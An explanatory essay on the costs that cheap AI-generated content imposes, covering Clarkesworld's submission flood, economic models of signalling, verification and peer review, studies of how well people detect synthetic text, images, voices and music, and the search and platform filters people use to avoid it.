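# The Costs of Detecting and Avoiding Cheap AI-Generated Content

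## What costs does cheap synthetic content create, and who could bear them?

Synthetic content is text, code, images, audio or video produced wholly or mostly by an AI model. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost anyone has been able to make it in minutes for little or no money, and people send large amounts of it to magazines, scientific journals, courts, employers and software projects. Some of it is useful, but much of it is AI slop, which is low-value material made quickly and in bulk. Recipients still have to check whether each item is any good, and this takes a human reader about as long as it did before. The work of checking, and the harm from mistakes made in it, often fall on people other than the sender.

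### The Clarkesworld case

*Clarkesworld*, an online monthly of science fiction and fantasy, takes unsolicited stories and pays 12 cents a word, a high rate for the field. Its founder and editor, Neil Clarke, told Quartz in 2023 that about 1,100 stories arrive in a normal month. A few had always been fraudulent. *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023) describes a slow rise in plagiarised stories from the early days of the pandemic. These were a minor nuisance, and the magazine handled them by banning the senders.

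After chatbots became available, Clarke counted about 50 apparently machine-written stories in December 2022 and twice as many in January, according to Marketplace's *What happens when robots write sci-fi?* (2023). In NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023), he said he had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones in February by noon on the 20th. He closed the submission form the same day.

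The 500 submissions overwhelmed the magazine's process by their number, though none came close to publication. The senders had "absolutely no hope of selling to us", Clarke told Fortune (2023). Most were unfamiliar with the genre and had seen videos promising easy money from ChatGPT. Many had apparently pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the output.

*AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers* (Burke, 2024) recounts that the form reopened in mid-March 2023 with a filter that volunteers had helped Clarke build. Submissions have kept rising. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports 14,805 for 2025, or 1,233 a month, roughly 130 a month more than the year before. That total excludes the generated stories that led to bans but includes stories that Clarke suspected without being sure, which also rose by roughly 130 a month. The increase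 in suspected stories therefore accounts for the year's growth, and Clarke says none of those stories stood a chance of reaching the second round.

The filter is a form of screening, which means deciding which incoming items deserve attention, before or instead of evaluating them fully. Clarke described it in a May 2025 blog post. His own software checks every story for patterns that he keeps secret and changes regularly. Stories that raise no suspicion go to the slush readers, who read unsolicited work. The rest go into a separate queue that only Clarke reads. If he is certain that a story is generated or plagiarised, he bans the sender. If he is 99% convinced, he rejects the story and flags the author for scrutiny next time. If he thinks the software got it wrong, he moves the story back to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of these.

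The arrangement doesn't save time, and Clarke never meant it to. He calls it a pressure valve that keeps his team's attention on the main queue during surges, some of them much worse than the one that shut the magazine to submissions in 2023. It creates substantial extra work for Clarke and delays honest writers whose stories land in the wrong queue by anything from hours to a couple of weeks. He sees no sign in his data that such misfilings have affected final decisions. That is somewhat reassuring, but the data can only include the errors he noticed. If both the software and Clarke misjudged a human story, it would be recorded as a correct rejection. Still, the magazine has survived and remains open to submissions. Liptak (2026) notes in *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades* that it turned twenty in October 2026, having published 241 issues.

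### What the effort of writing used to do

According to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, a magazine with a handful of staff used to be able to read everything strangers sent it because the difficulty of writing kept the volume down. Courts, journals, newspapers' letters pages and employers also relied on this limit, though nobody had designed it.

Finishing a short story was also a costly signal to the editor, meaning an act that is informative because it is harder or more expensive for people who lack the quality it signals. A person with no interest in fiction would seldom spend weeks on a story. The work was better evidence of seriousness than of talent, since bad writers work hard too, but few people were serious enough to submit a story at all. A story generated in two minutes doesn't give the editor this evidence.

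Nothing comparable happened to reading. Before ChatGPT, a piece of media took longer to produce than to consume. In *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping*, Sethi (2026) argues that this has now reversed, since a story takes minutes to generate but hours to read and evaluate. These figures are Sethi's impressions, not measurements, but a small invented example shows the effect of even a smaller gap.

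Suppose a story takes 2 minutes to generate and 30 minutes to reject. Someone who sends 100 of them spends a little over 3 hours, while the reviewer spends 50. Writing 100 stories by hand, at 20 hours each, would have taken the sender 2,000 hours, so they would never have arrived. The reviewer spends the same time per story in both cases, but generating the stories removes the effort that would have kept the sender from submitting them.

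Thirty minutes is too long for the stories of early 2023, which Clarke found easy to reject. Even if he needed only 2 minutes for each, the same as the sender, the imbalance would remain because there are many senders and one editor. If fifty people each submit ten stories, each person spends 20 minutes and the editor spends nearly 17 hours.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why hopeless submissions keep coming. At 12 cents a word, a 4,000-word story earns $480. If a generated story had a one in a thousand chance of selling, each submission would be worth 48 cents on average. A sender who spent two minutes on each would make about $14 an hour, while a writer who spent 20 hours on a story with the same odds would make less than 3 cents an hour. The true odds at *Clarkesworld* were closer to zero, but a sender who misjudges them loses only two minutes, which does little to discourage another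 attempt. The makers of the videos profit from views and course fees whether or not any story sells, and Clarke told Burke that he regards them as the real scammers.

Courts, employers and some peer reviewers already use AI to read what they receive, according to Schneier on Security. This reduces the work of a first read but adds a new source of error that someone has to check for.

### Four different costs

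Synthetic content creates at least four different burdens, and a measure that reduces one can easily increase another.

**Detecting synthetic origin** means finding out whether an AI made an item. Programs called detectors do some of this work by estimating whether an item is AI-made. They can produce false positives, which are human-made items wrongly flagged as AI-made, and false negatives, which are AI-made items that pass as human. Without detectors, people have to do the work themselves. Translunar Travelers Lounge (2026), a magazine that removed a story after concluding that its author had broken the submission rules, rejects detection software because of its false positives. Its editors now research the telltale signs of current models' writing and look into authors' publishing histories, which is slow work.

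**Verifying quality.** Verification cost is the time or money needed to find out whether an item is correct or as described. For fiction, that mostly means reading it. This cost existed long before AI. Of the 14,805 stories *Clarkesworld* received in 2025, 179 (about one in 83) reached the second round, so nearly all first-round reading is spent on stories the magazine will reject. Synthetic submissions add to a queue that already consisted mostly of such stories. An editor can save time by giving up after a page, but may miss a story that starts slowly.

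**Avoiding unwanted content.** Avoidance cost is what people spend or give up to keep away from unwanted synthetic content, including the good items they miss. *Clarkesworld* closed to all submissions for about three weeks in 2023 to keep out generated stories. With his figures for 2025, Clarke reported that the magazine had also put its short submission windows for work in other languages on hold because of the time AI now takes up, although they had produced very good results. The essay from Schneier on Security predicts that outlets which want only human writing will have to confine themselves to authors they trust. Clarke had considered that in 2023 and thought the field would stagnate without new voices.

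Editors can make **wrong decisions** by accepting bad work or rejecting good work. Accepting bad work is the more visible error. Apex Magazine's *AI Statement* announced in 2026 that the magazine would remove a story it suspected of AI assistance and send every reader a free amended issue. Editor-in-chief Lesley Conner wrote in the magazine's *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* that this one story had taken a "massive" amount of the whole team's time and mental energy, and that for the first time in 15 years Conner had truly questioned whether the job was worth it.

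The opposite error, rejecting a beginner's honest work as synthetic, is hard to detect because the magazine doesn't find out it was wrong. Translunar Travelers Lounge thinks the risk is greatest for unpublished authors, translated work, people writing in a second language and writers from non-Western cultures. Weighing the two errors is partly a matter of values. Romie Stott, the poetry editor at Strange Horizons, has chosen to read without suspicion and accept that some cheats will get through: "I'd rather do that than block people who should have been let in."

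### "Made by AI" and "bad"

The first two costs involve separate questions, whether an AI made something and whether it is any good. They are easy to confuse because, in early 2023, a single reading usually answered both. The generated stories were so poor that readers could tell an AI had written them. Since then, poor quality has become a less reliable sign of AI origin.

Magazines were turning down weak stories by human authors long before ChatGPT, and text written with AI can present sound work. For example, Schneier on Security points out that a researcher whose first language isn't English may use AI for the kind of writing help that better-funded colleagues used to buy from human editors.

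Literary editors have also begun to suspect AI in work that they or their peers admired. In December 2026, The Martello Journal's *We Got Hosed* (2026) apologised for a piece that its editors had enjoyed and now firmly believe is AI-generated, though the contributor denies it. The editors think they overlooked its flaws because it flattered their opinions. A similar dispute surrounds a story in *Granta* that won a regional Commonwealth prize. Futurism reported that the judges praised its "precise yet richly evocative language" before readers said it was machine-written and a detector classified it as AI-generated. Neither the accusations nor the detector's result proves who wrote it.

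People can judge an item's quality by examining it, whether that means reading a story, running code or checking a calculation. Finding out who or what made it increasingly requires evidence from outside the item, such as early drafts, notes, or a conversation in which the author can explain the choices made. Solarpunk Magazine, which withdrew two stories in 2026, relies on such evidence and says that AI writing is getting harder to spot by reading alone.

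The test that matters depends on what the recipient wants. Someone who needs a bug fixed may care only whether the fix works. *Clarkesworld* also cares about origin. Its rules exclude anything written, developed, translated or assisted by AI tools, and authors must declare that they used none. Clarke doesn't think generated stories are good enough anyway, but he adds that the magazine doesn't publish mysteries or romances either, and nobody demands that he judge those on their merits. Editors also find it hard to decide which uses of AI a rule about origin should cover. After its apology, *The Martello Journal* was still unsure whether to object to grammar checkers, or to AI used for research or translation.

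### Who may end up paying

Five parties can bear these costs: the producer who sends the item; the magazine, marketplace or other platform that takes it in; the paid or volunteer screener who sorts submissions; the end reader or buyer; and the honest producer, whose real work has to compete in the same queue. One person can hold two of these positions, as Clarke does when he maintains the software and then reads whatever it sets aside.

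Economists use the term externality for a cost that an action imposes on people who had no part in the decision. An example is an aspiring novelist who hears back from *Clarkesworld* two weeks late because strangers sent it AI-generated stories in the hope of easy money. Clarke fits the definition slightly less well, since he chose to keep submissions open. In 2023 he told Quartz he hoped ChatGPT would start charging its users, which he thought would stop the flood of submissions at once. A charge would have moved part of the cost back to the people causing it. A reading fee at the magazine would do something similar, but every writer would have to pay it. Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) reported Clarke's objection that a fee "sacrifices too many legit authors".

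Cost incidence refers to who finally bears a cost, which may not be the party that pays it first. For example, *Apex* paid to send out its amended issue, but if it recovered the money by raising its subscription price, its readers bore the cost.

Time and suspicion are harder to pass on than money. Conner describes feeling obliged to treat every author as a suspect until the story is "proven human", and the author has to prove it. Solarpunk Magazine's statement mentions notes and early drafts. One commenter on it explained that they write short stories without an outline and polish as they go, so they have no earlier drafts, and asked what they were supposed to show an editor.

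## What does economic theory predict when writing costs less than checking?

Decades before ChatGPT, economists worked out what happens when buyers can't judge quality. More recent models add the most important shortage here, people's time for checking. Most of these newer models are about scientific papers, but much of the reasoning applies to any queue of unsolicited work.

### Hidden quality and costly signals

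George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars showed how bad products can drive out good ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) presents the argument in simple algebra. As an invented example, suppose buyers value a good item at $10 and a bad one at $2 but can't tell them apart, and sellers of good items won't accept less than $6. If a quarter of the items are bad, buyers will pay up to $8 for one picked at random, so the good sellers stay. If 60% are bad, buyers will pay only $5.20, so the good sellers leave and only bad items remain. Akerlof takes the share of bad items as given, but AI can raise it by making bad items easier to produce. In this example, the good sellers leave once that share passes one half.

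Michael Spence asked how good sellers could set themselves apart. In his best-known example, job applicants signal their ability through education, which he assumes teaches them nothing useful. The signal works only if its cost differs enough between able and less able applicants. Suppose employers pay $6 more to people who have completed a certain number of courses, and each course costs an able applicant $1 in effort and a less able one $2. A requirement of four courses separates the two groups, because able applicants would spend $4 to earn the extra $6, while less able ones would have to spend $8.

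If AI cut the cost of each course to a tenth for both groups, employers could restore the signal by requiring 40 courses. If it made the cost the same for both groups, no requirement could distinguish them. Generating a short story is close to the second case, because it takes a serious writer and an indifferent one the same two minutes.

Asking for more also has drawbacks. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. The market can still learn which workers are able. But weaker workers buy AI output to improve their submissions, so unless AI is very cheap, the strongest have to work harder than before to stay ahead. In education, where the submitted work is useful only as a signal of ability, no worker gains from this and most lose.

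*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models authors who signal quality through the scope of their papers and an editor who decides how closely referees should examine them. As papers become easier to produce, the editor has to demand more scope to stop weak authors from imitating strong ones, which gives referees more to check. Eventually the checking would take more time than any finite pool of referees has, so the editor has to start treating strong and weak authors more alike.

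### Kuhle's model of ignoring, checking and trusting

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, leaves signals out. In this model a paper reveals nothing about its quality until someone checks it, and all that readers have to go on is the author's reputation, ρ. This is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a paper by that author is correct. A correct result is worth V to a reader who uses it, and an incorrect one does damage D. For each paper, readers have three options:

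- **Ignore it**, for a payoff of 0.
- **Trust it** without checking, for an average payoff of ρV − (1 − ρ)D.
- **Verify it** and use it only if it is correct, for an average payoff of ρV − c_v, where c_v is the cost of a check.

Readers together have a fixed amount of attention, A, and each check takes κ units of it. The cost c_v is the value of what readers could have gained by spending that time on another paper, so it rises as more papers compete for their attention.

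Comparing the payoffs gives two cutoffs for the author's reputation, ρ. Checking beats ignoring if ρ is at least ρ_L = c_v/V, and it beats trusting if ρ is below ρ_H = 1 − c_v/D. Suppose V = 1, D = 2 and c_v = 0.35. At ρ = 0.2, checking yields 0.2 on average, which is less than its cost of 0.35, so readers ignore the paper. At ρ = 0.5, checking yields 0.15 after costs and trusting loses 0.5, so readers check. At ρ = 0.9, trusting yields 0.7 and checking yields 0.55 after costs, so readers trust the paper.

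Authors write more when writing costs less and when readers are more likely to use their work. An author gains b_0 from each paper even if nobody reads it, for example because it lengthens a list of publications, and a further b if readers use it. Writing n papers costs c_w·n²/2, so an author whose papers each have probability u of being used writes (b_0 + b·u)/c_w of them. Halving c_w doubles this number if u stays the same.

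When c_w falls, readers' attention is spread over more papers and c_v rises, which moves ρ_L up and ρ_H down. Readers stop checking outsiders because the occasional good result no longer justifies the time. They also trust more of the established authors without checking, because catching an occasional mistake doesn't justify the time either. As c_w approaches zero, so does the share of papers that readers check. In the limit, they use a paper only if its author's reputation is at least D/(V + D), which is two thirds in this example.

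Kuhle illustrates the model with reputations spread evenly from 0 to 1, V = 1, D = 2 and b_0 = b = 1. The cost of a check, c_v, then settles where 1.5 − 2c_v − 0.375c_v² equals A·c_w/κ. If that ratio is 1.5 or more, readers have time to check everything. Kuhle starts one example at 0.75, where readers have half the attention they would need to check everything, and c_v is about 0.35. If writing becomes ten times cheaper, the ratio drops to 0.075 and c_v rises to about 0.64. The table gives the results, along with a case in which checking also gets cheaper.

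| | Starting point | Writing 10 times cheaper | Writing 10 times cheaper, checking 5 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations that readers ignore | below 0.35 | below 0.64 | below 0.51 |
| Reputations that readers check | 0.35 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Reputations that readers trust | above 0.82 | above 0.68 | above 0.74 |
| Share of papers checked | 52% | 5.6% | 27% |
| Share of trusted papers that are wrong | 9% | 16% | 13% |
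| Share of ignored papers that are correct | 18% | 32% | 26% |

In the second column, authors produce about nine times as many papers, while readers check the same number as before. An author with a reputation of 0.6, who is right more often than wrong, loses every reader. An author at 0.75 gains readers' use of more papers. Readers used to discard the quarter of that author's papers that failed a check, and now they use them all. This harms readers, who rely on more incorrect papers, and outsiders, whose good work goes unread.

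### When cheaper checking reverses the result

The cost of writing and the attention needed per check affect the outcome only through the ratio A·c_w/κ. With A fixed, the verified band widens only if the attention needed per check falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing. If both fall tenfold, the same authors get checked as before. If the cost of writing falls tenfold but the attention needed per check falls only fivefold, outsiders are worse placed than at the start, as the last column of the table shows. If the attention needed per check instead fell twentyfold, the ratio would be 1.5 and readers could check everything.

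This condition is hard to meet, because an AI tool that helps reviewers a lot can still leave them further behind if authors gain more from the same technology. Kuhle doesn't estimate how fast either cost is falling, so we can't use the model to tell which way any particular field is moving. The balance presumably varies a lot, since some checks, like running a test on code, are much easier to automate than others.

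### AI summaries and AI referees

Readers who can't keep up with the literature might ask an AI to summarise it. Kuhle considers a question with two possible answers. Each careful paper independently gives the right answer with probability q, while papers that adopt the same AI's answer are all right or all wrong together. If the summary reports the majority view of a large literature, it is reliable as long as the share of AI-written papers stays below 1 − 1/(2q), which is 37.5% for q = 0.8.

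Suppose there are 1,000 papers and the AI's answer is wrong. If 300 papers adopt that answer, and 560 of the 700 careful papers are right and 140 are wrong, then right papers outnumber wrong ones by 560 to 440. If 400 adopt it, wrong papers outnumber right ones by 520 to 480, and the summary then repeats the AI's mistake to everyone who asks.

An AI referee makes this worse if it favors papers that agree with it. Suppose it accepts all of those and half of the papers that disagree. In the case with 300 AI-written papers, it accepts all 440 wrong papers, which share its error, but only 280 of the 560 correct ones, so the summary is wrong. The share of AI-written papers above which the summary is wrong drops from 37.5% to 16.7%. If the referee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers that disagree with it, the summary would be wrong even with no AI-written papers.

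Cheap writing pushes the literature towards these thresholds because it doesn't make independent research cheaper. Suppose a tenth of authors copy the AI, while the rest do independent research that costs as much per paper as the writing. The copiers then produce 18% of all papers. If writing becomes ten times cheaper and the cost of research stays the same, their share rises to 55%, even though the number of copiers hasn't changed.

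These results depend on AI-written papers sharing errors. Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. That overlap is substantial, but well short of the complete agreement assumed in the main version of Kuhle's model. Kuhle also shows that the threshold rises if papers written with AI only sometimes adopt its answer. The model assumes an unusually poor referee, one that is no more likely to accept a correct dissenting paper than an incorrect one. A referee that could recognise good evidence would do less damage. Kuhle proposes letting summaries draw on unrefereed preprints, which would bring the threshold back to 37.5% but no higher.

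### How a flood makes review less accurate

In Kuhle's model, readers check fewer authors but never make a mistake when they check. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) examine what happens when a heavier workload makes reviews less accurate.

In the model, each author has a rough idea of how good their paper is, and a leading journal has room for a fixed share of all papers. Authors submit if their chance of acceptance is at least c/v, where c is the cost of submitting and v is the value of getting in. If v is five times c, a one-in-five chance is enough. As more papers arrive, editors have to ask their best referees to do more or turn to less suitable ones. Reviews become noisier, so weaker papers have a better chance, which encourages more authors to submit.

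Bergstrom and Gross mostly discuss growing rewards for publication, but who submits depends only on the ratio of the reward, v, to the cost of submitting, c. If AI halved c, a one in ten chance of acceptance, rather than one in five, would justify submitting, just as if v had doubled. AI's effect is probably smaller than that, because c also includes the delay in publishing elsewhere, which AI doesn't shorten.

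In their 2025 preprint, *Will anyone review this paper?*, Bergstrom and Gross describe a cycle that makes a surge in submissions larger and slows the recovery from it, after which the system normally settles at a new, heavier load. They say the cycle could in principle continue until every author submits every paper, but they consider this unlikely under reasonable settings. Kuhle cites their work as evidence that growing volume can push peer review "into collapse", which is a stronger claim than they make.

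In their model, noisier reviewing hurts referees, who have more to read, and authors as a group, who submit more papers for the same number of places. The effect on readers is ambiguous, but *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) uses a different model of peer review, in which the quality of accepted papers falls as submissions grow.

A journal can protect its referees by rejecting more papers without review. Bergstrom and Gross find that if there were only one journal, this would help authors, referees and readers, provided the editor has reasonable judgment. But journals share referees. Each journal gets the full benefit of a review it requests, while exhausting referees hurts every journal, so journals reject too few papers without review. Journals also can't attract more help by raising wages, since most referees work unpaid. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that paying referees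 could end this overuse, but volunteers might then decide their time is worth more than the fee.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Kuhle treats the total amount of attention as fixed. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share that referees accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Together, these figures suggest that the number of accepted invitations stayed about the same or rose slightly, which fits a fixed total fairly well. But the total may not stay fixed. In Achim's model, referees volunteer according to how much they expect their time to contribute to science, so they withdraw when more of it goes to weak papers, leaving even less attention for reviewing. Kuhle adds that writing more papers may also take time away from checking.

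The model also makes the simplifying assumption that checks are perfect. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), which simulates a redesigned review process, puts the correlation between a single full review and a paper's quality at only about 0.54. Kuhle notes that the verified band still shrinks from both sides if checks miss some errors. But imperfect checks hurt outsiders even before any flood. With V = 1, D = 2 and checks that catch half of all errors, an author with a reputation below 0.5 isn't worth checking even if checking takes no time, because too many mistakes would get through.

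In Kuhle's model, readers also know every author's **reputation** exactly, and it never changes. In practice, newcomers have no record and need readers to build one, so they could go unread long after the flood of papers ends. Trusted authors might become careless once nobody checks them, and someone who writes ten times as many papers would probably make more errors per paper. These problems would make the outcome worse than the model predicts.

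Reputation can also distort the checks that do take place. Kuhle cites an experiment with a paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a junior colleague. Of the referees who saw only the junior colleague's name, 65% recommended rejection. The figure was 48% among those who saw no name, and 23% among those who saw only the laureate's.

The results of Achim's model also depend heavily on how much information the gatekeeper has. If the editor could observe the quality of each author's work, cheaper production would never reduce the amount of verified knowledge, and might increase it. The losses arise because the editor has to spend reviewing time on the wrong papers to discourage imitation.

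**A quick first look** at the content might serve some of the purpose that reputation serves in Kuhle's model. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) analyzes a process in which a quick, unreliable screen covers many items and careful checks cover only the most promising. Even a poor screen can help a great deal. At best, the extra gain from screening grows with the square root of the number of items screened, so screening four times as many would double it. But this holds only if the share of worthwhile items and the accuracy of the screen stay the same, and a flood of slop lowers at least the share of worthwhile items. The gain also grows far more slowly unless the screen gives a few items exceptionally high scores.

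*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes having twenty peers sort short summaries of each paper before anyone reads it in full. In simulations, this design does better than today's system until peers' judgments become about six times as noisy as they are now. However, the simulations don't include low-effort submissions, which are the main concern here.

*The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) compares two ways for a journal to handle papers its referees can't reach: reject them unread, or let an imperfect AI tool decide. In the paper's main example, referees reach a quarter of submissions, and the tool passes three quarters of the good papers and a fifth of the bad ones. If fewer than 41% of submissions are good, the journal's approval is worth more when it rejects the rest unread. Above that share, its approval is worth more when it uses the tool.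 A flood of poor submissions therefore favors rejecting papers unread. This hurts authors whose good papers the referees don't reach, although a rejection is weak evidence against a paper if everyone knows the journal may not have read it. Once authors can run the same tool, they can fix whatever it detects without improving the research, and if that is easy enough, every paper the tool screens will pass.

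Finally, the equations imply that readers **benefit overall from the extra content**, though Kuhle's warnings may suggest otherwise. In the example where writing becomes ten times cheaper, readers use about 7.6 times as many correct results as before. They also use 33 times as many wrong results, whose share of the papers in use rises from about 4% to 15%. Even after subtracting the damage from these errors, readers' total payoff grows more than fivefold.

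That gain assumes, generously, that using a paper takes no attention and that the hundredth correct paper on a subject is worth as much as the first. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) drops the first assumption and has AI content make searching harder for everyone. If consumers are sensitive enough to this clutter, cheaper production lowers total welfare even though prices fall.

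The evidence from books suggests a gain much smaller than fivefold. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that books containing AI text made up more than half of the 2025 total. Average use and ratings fell, but the number of modestly used books rose. They estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, "only modestly". Their May 2026 version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, put the increase at 7% in 2025, but the later abstract omits that figure. Goldberg and Lam (2025) report a more favorable result for creative goods such as images, music and writing. They found that generative AI displaced some work made without it, but so many new producers entered that the quality and variety of what people bought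 rose.

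## What do ordinary readers, viewers and listeners pay?

Editors like Clarke check submissions as part of their job, but members of the public have to check what they read, watch and hear in their own time. They rarely have drafts or publishing histories to go on. They also bear the consequences when they fall for synthetic items or dismiss genuine ones as fake.

### How well people recognise synthetic content

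Most people are only a little better than guessing at identifying AI-generated content, though the results vary a lot with the medium. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Seventeen, with 2,285 participants in total, concluded that people couldn't reliably beat chance, while six concluded that they could. People did best with voices, less well with images and worst with text, where only 2 of 24 results were clearly above 50%.

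That count probably makes readers of text look worse than they are. Ramos bases the margins of error on the number of judges, not the number of judgments, so two raters who spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy don't qualify as clearly better than chance. On the other hand, most experimenters tell people to look out for AI. In one study of 21 women, those who knew that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

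How accurately people identify AI-generated images depends heavily on which images the researchers choose. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85% on a mix of real portraits and ones made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 deliberately difficult images, and its 165 participants averaged 54%. Within a single experiment in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised some AI images 99% of the time and others only 32%. Someone who wants to deceive can generate many images and post the most convincing one, so the harder tests may better indicate how often people spot deliberate fakes.

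In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played short clips to 300 listeners, who correctly identified 61% of the clones as fake and 67% of the real voices as real. Another 304 listeners heard pairs of clips. When one clip was a real voice and the other was its clone, they thought both were the same person about 80% of the time. None of the listeners knew the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that people may do better with the voice of a partner or close friend.

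**Music.** *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 listeners pairs of songs, each with one human song and one made with the AI service Suno. When listeners picked one song as AI-made, they were right 53% of the time if the songs were paired at random and 66% if the songs were similar. But in 43% of cases they answered "both", "neither" or "can't tell", so about a third of all answers were correct.

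A more widely reported figure comes from the streaming company Deezer (2025), which promotes its own AI detection tool. It commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% of them failed to classify all three tracks they heard correctly as AI-generated or human-made. Random guessing would have produced a failure rate of 87.5%, so either many people declined to guess or the tracks misled them. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three tracks were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by Juicy Lucy. Different tracks might well have produced a very different figure.

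**Video.** In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 US adults watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They correctly identified 62.5% as real or AI-generated. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers were right 60% of the time. They recognised 79% of the clips that an AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from a text description.

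### Who can afford to be vigilant

Some people are far better than others at recognizing AI-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge whether articles of under 1,000 words were written by a human or by AI. The four who seldom or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones, about what guessing would give. On the same articles, the five who often used the models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles were generated with instructions to sound human. The infrequent users were nearly as confident as the frequent users, at 4.0 against 4.4 on a five-point scale.

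This is a small group, and four of the five were chosen because their backgrounds resembled that of the first person who did well. The models also date from 2024, though there is a little evidence that the skill still works on newer ones. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader correctly classified 108 of 120 introductions to research papers, half of them written by Claude. Prompting Claude with the standard structure for such introductions didn't help it pass as human, since the reader caught all 30 of those and 24 of the 30 it wrote from a basic prompt.

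Expert checking is expensive. Russell and colleagues paid each expert $2 per article, which they estimated at $15 to $30 an hour. That implies 4 to 8 minutes per article, including writing an explanation. Having five experts vote on an article therefore costs $10 and takes 20 to 40 minutes of labour, when most people could read the article in about four minutes. A newspaper might pay that to settle a serious accusation, but nobody would pay it for everything they read.

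The easiest way to learn to spot AI text is to use language models a lot. People who edit AI text for a living learn this at work, whereas people who refuse to use AI are likely to be among the worst at spotting its output, though they may be the keenest to avoid it. The skill can also fail when models change. One of the five experts caught over 85% of the articles from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those from o1-pro, and none when o1-pro had instructions to sound human.

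Heavy use of AI tools doesn't guarantee good judgment in other media either. Xue and colleagues found that people who used AI tools more were more overconfident about spotting AI video. They overrated their scores and their rank among other people, and were too sure of individual answers. On average, participants predicted their scores almost perfectly but ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high. Those who were too sure of individual answers were also more willing to share the clips.

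Training can help people recognize AI-generated images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), US government analysts judged images better after an expert took them through 57 examples in 30 minutes. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), seeing examples raised people's recognition of AI images from 42% to 56%, so they still missed nearly half. Most people, unlike the analysts, don't have an employer to arrange a lesson and would have to find the time themselves.

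Looking carefully also takes time. Pavão's participants spent 7.3 seconds on each image. At that rate, someone who scrolls past 200 images a day would need 24 minutes to examine them all. With an accuracy of 54%, they would learn almost nothing, so it makes sense not to examine most images.

### What filters and blocklists cost

People who can't spot synthetic content themselves can ask a search engine or platform to hide it. In Deezer's survey, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, and 40% said they would skip it if they came across it, though they would first have to recognise it.

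Search filters are the most developed option. DuckDuckGo lets users hide AI images for free, using public blocklists that include one compiled by hand by contributors to an open-source project. It also has a search page without AI features, and traffic to that page jumped in May 2026 after Google announced more AI in its own search. Engadget's *DuckDuckGo reports a surge in installs* gives an average week-on-week rise in visits of 22.7%. Manila Bulletin's *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' search is surging* (2026) reports that traffic tripled on 28 May and then stayed about 84% above its earlier average, and warns that some AI images may still appear.

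These are large increases from an unknown starting point. The page also removes AI-written answers and chatbot prompts, which many visitors may dislike more than AI images. The surge shows that people want less AI in search, but it doesn't show how many of them came to avoid slop.

Kagi, a search engine funded by subscriptions, asks its users to report slop. Kagi's *Introducing SlopStop* (2025) explains that staff check the reports and that users can hide AI images and videos. If more than about 80% of a website's pages are AI-generated, Kagi moves the whole site down its results, including any human-written pages. On mixed sites, it labels AI pages but doesn't move them down. Kagi's *Pricing* lists a starter plan at $5 a month for 300 searches, or about 1.7 cents each. The subscription also buys search without ads or tracking, so this isn't the price of avoiding slop alone.

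The most drastic tool is *Slop Evader*, a browser extension by Tega that limits searches to material posted before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. This excludes nearly everything made with recent AI, but also four years of news, research and other human writing. Very few people have accepted this loss to avoid AI content. The extension had 4,715 Firefox users in the summer of 2026.

Social media users have less control. Pinterest lets them switch off AI images in chosen categories, but Social Media Today notes that this works only when Pinterest detects that an image is AI-generated. TikTok added a slider that reduces AI videos but, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok's New Tool Helps Users Control AI-Generated Content*, can't remove them completely. One difficulty, according to eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos*, is that creators forget to label their videos,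 and labels can disappear when someone downloads and reposts a video. Users can also train a feed by rejecting what they don't want, but 404 Media's *Pinterest is drowning in a sea of AI slop and auto-moderation* describes this as a drain on their time.

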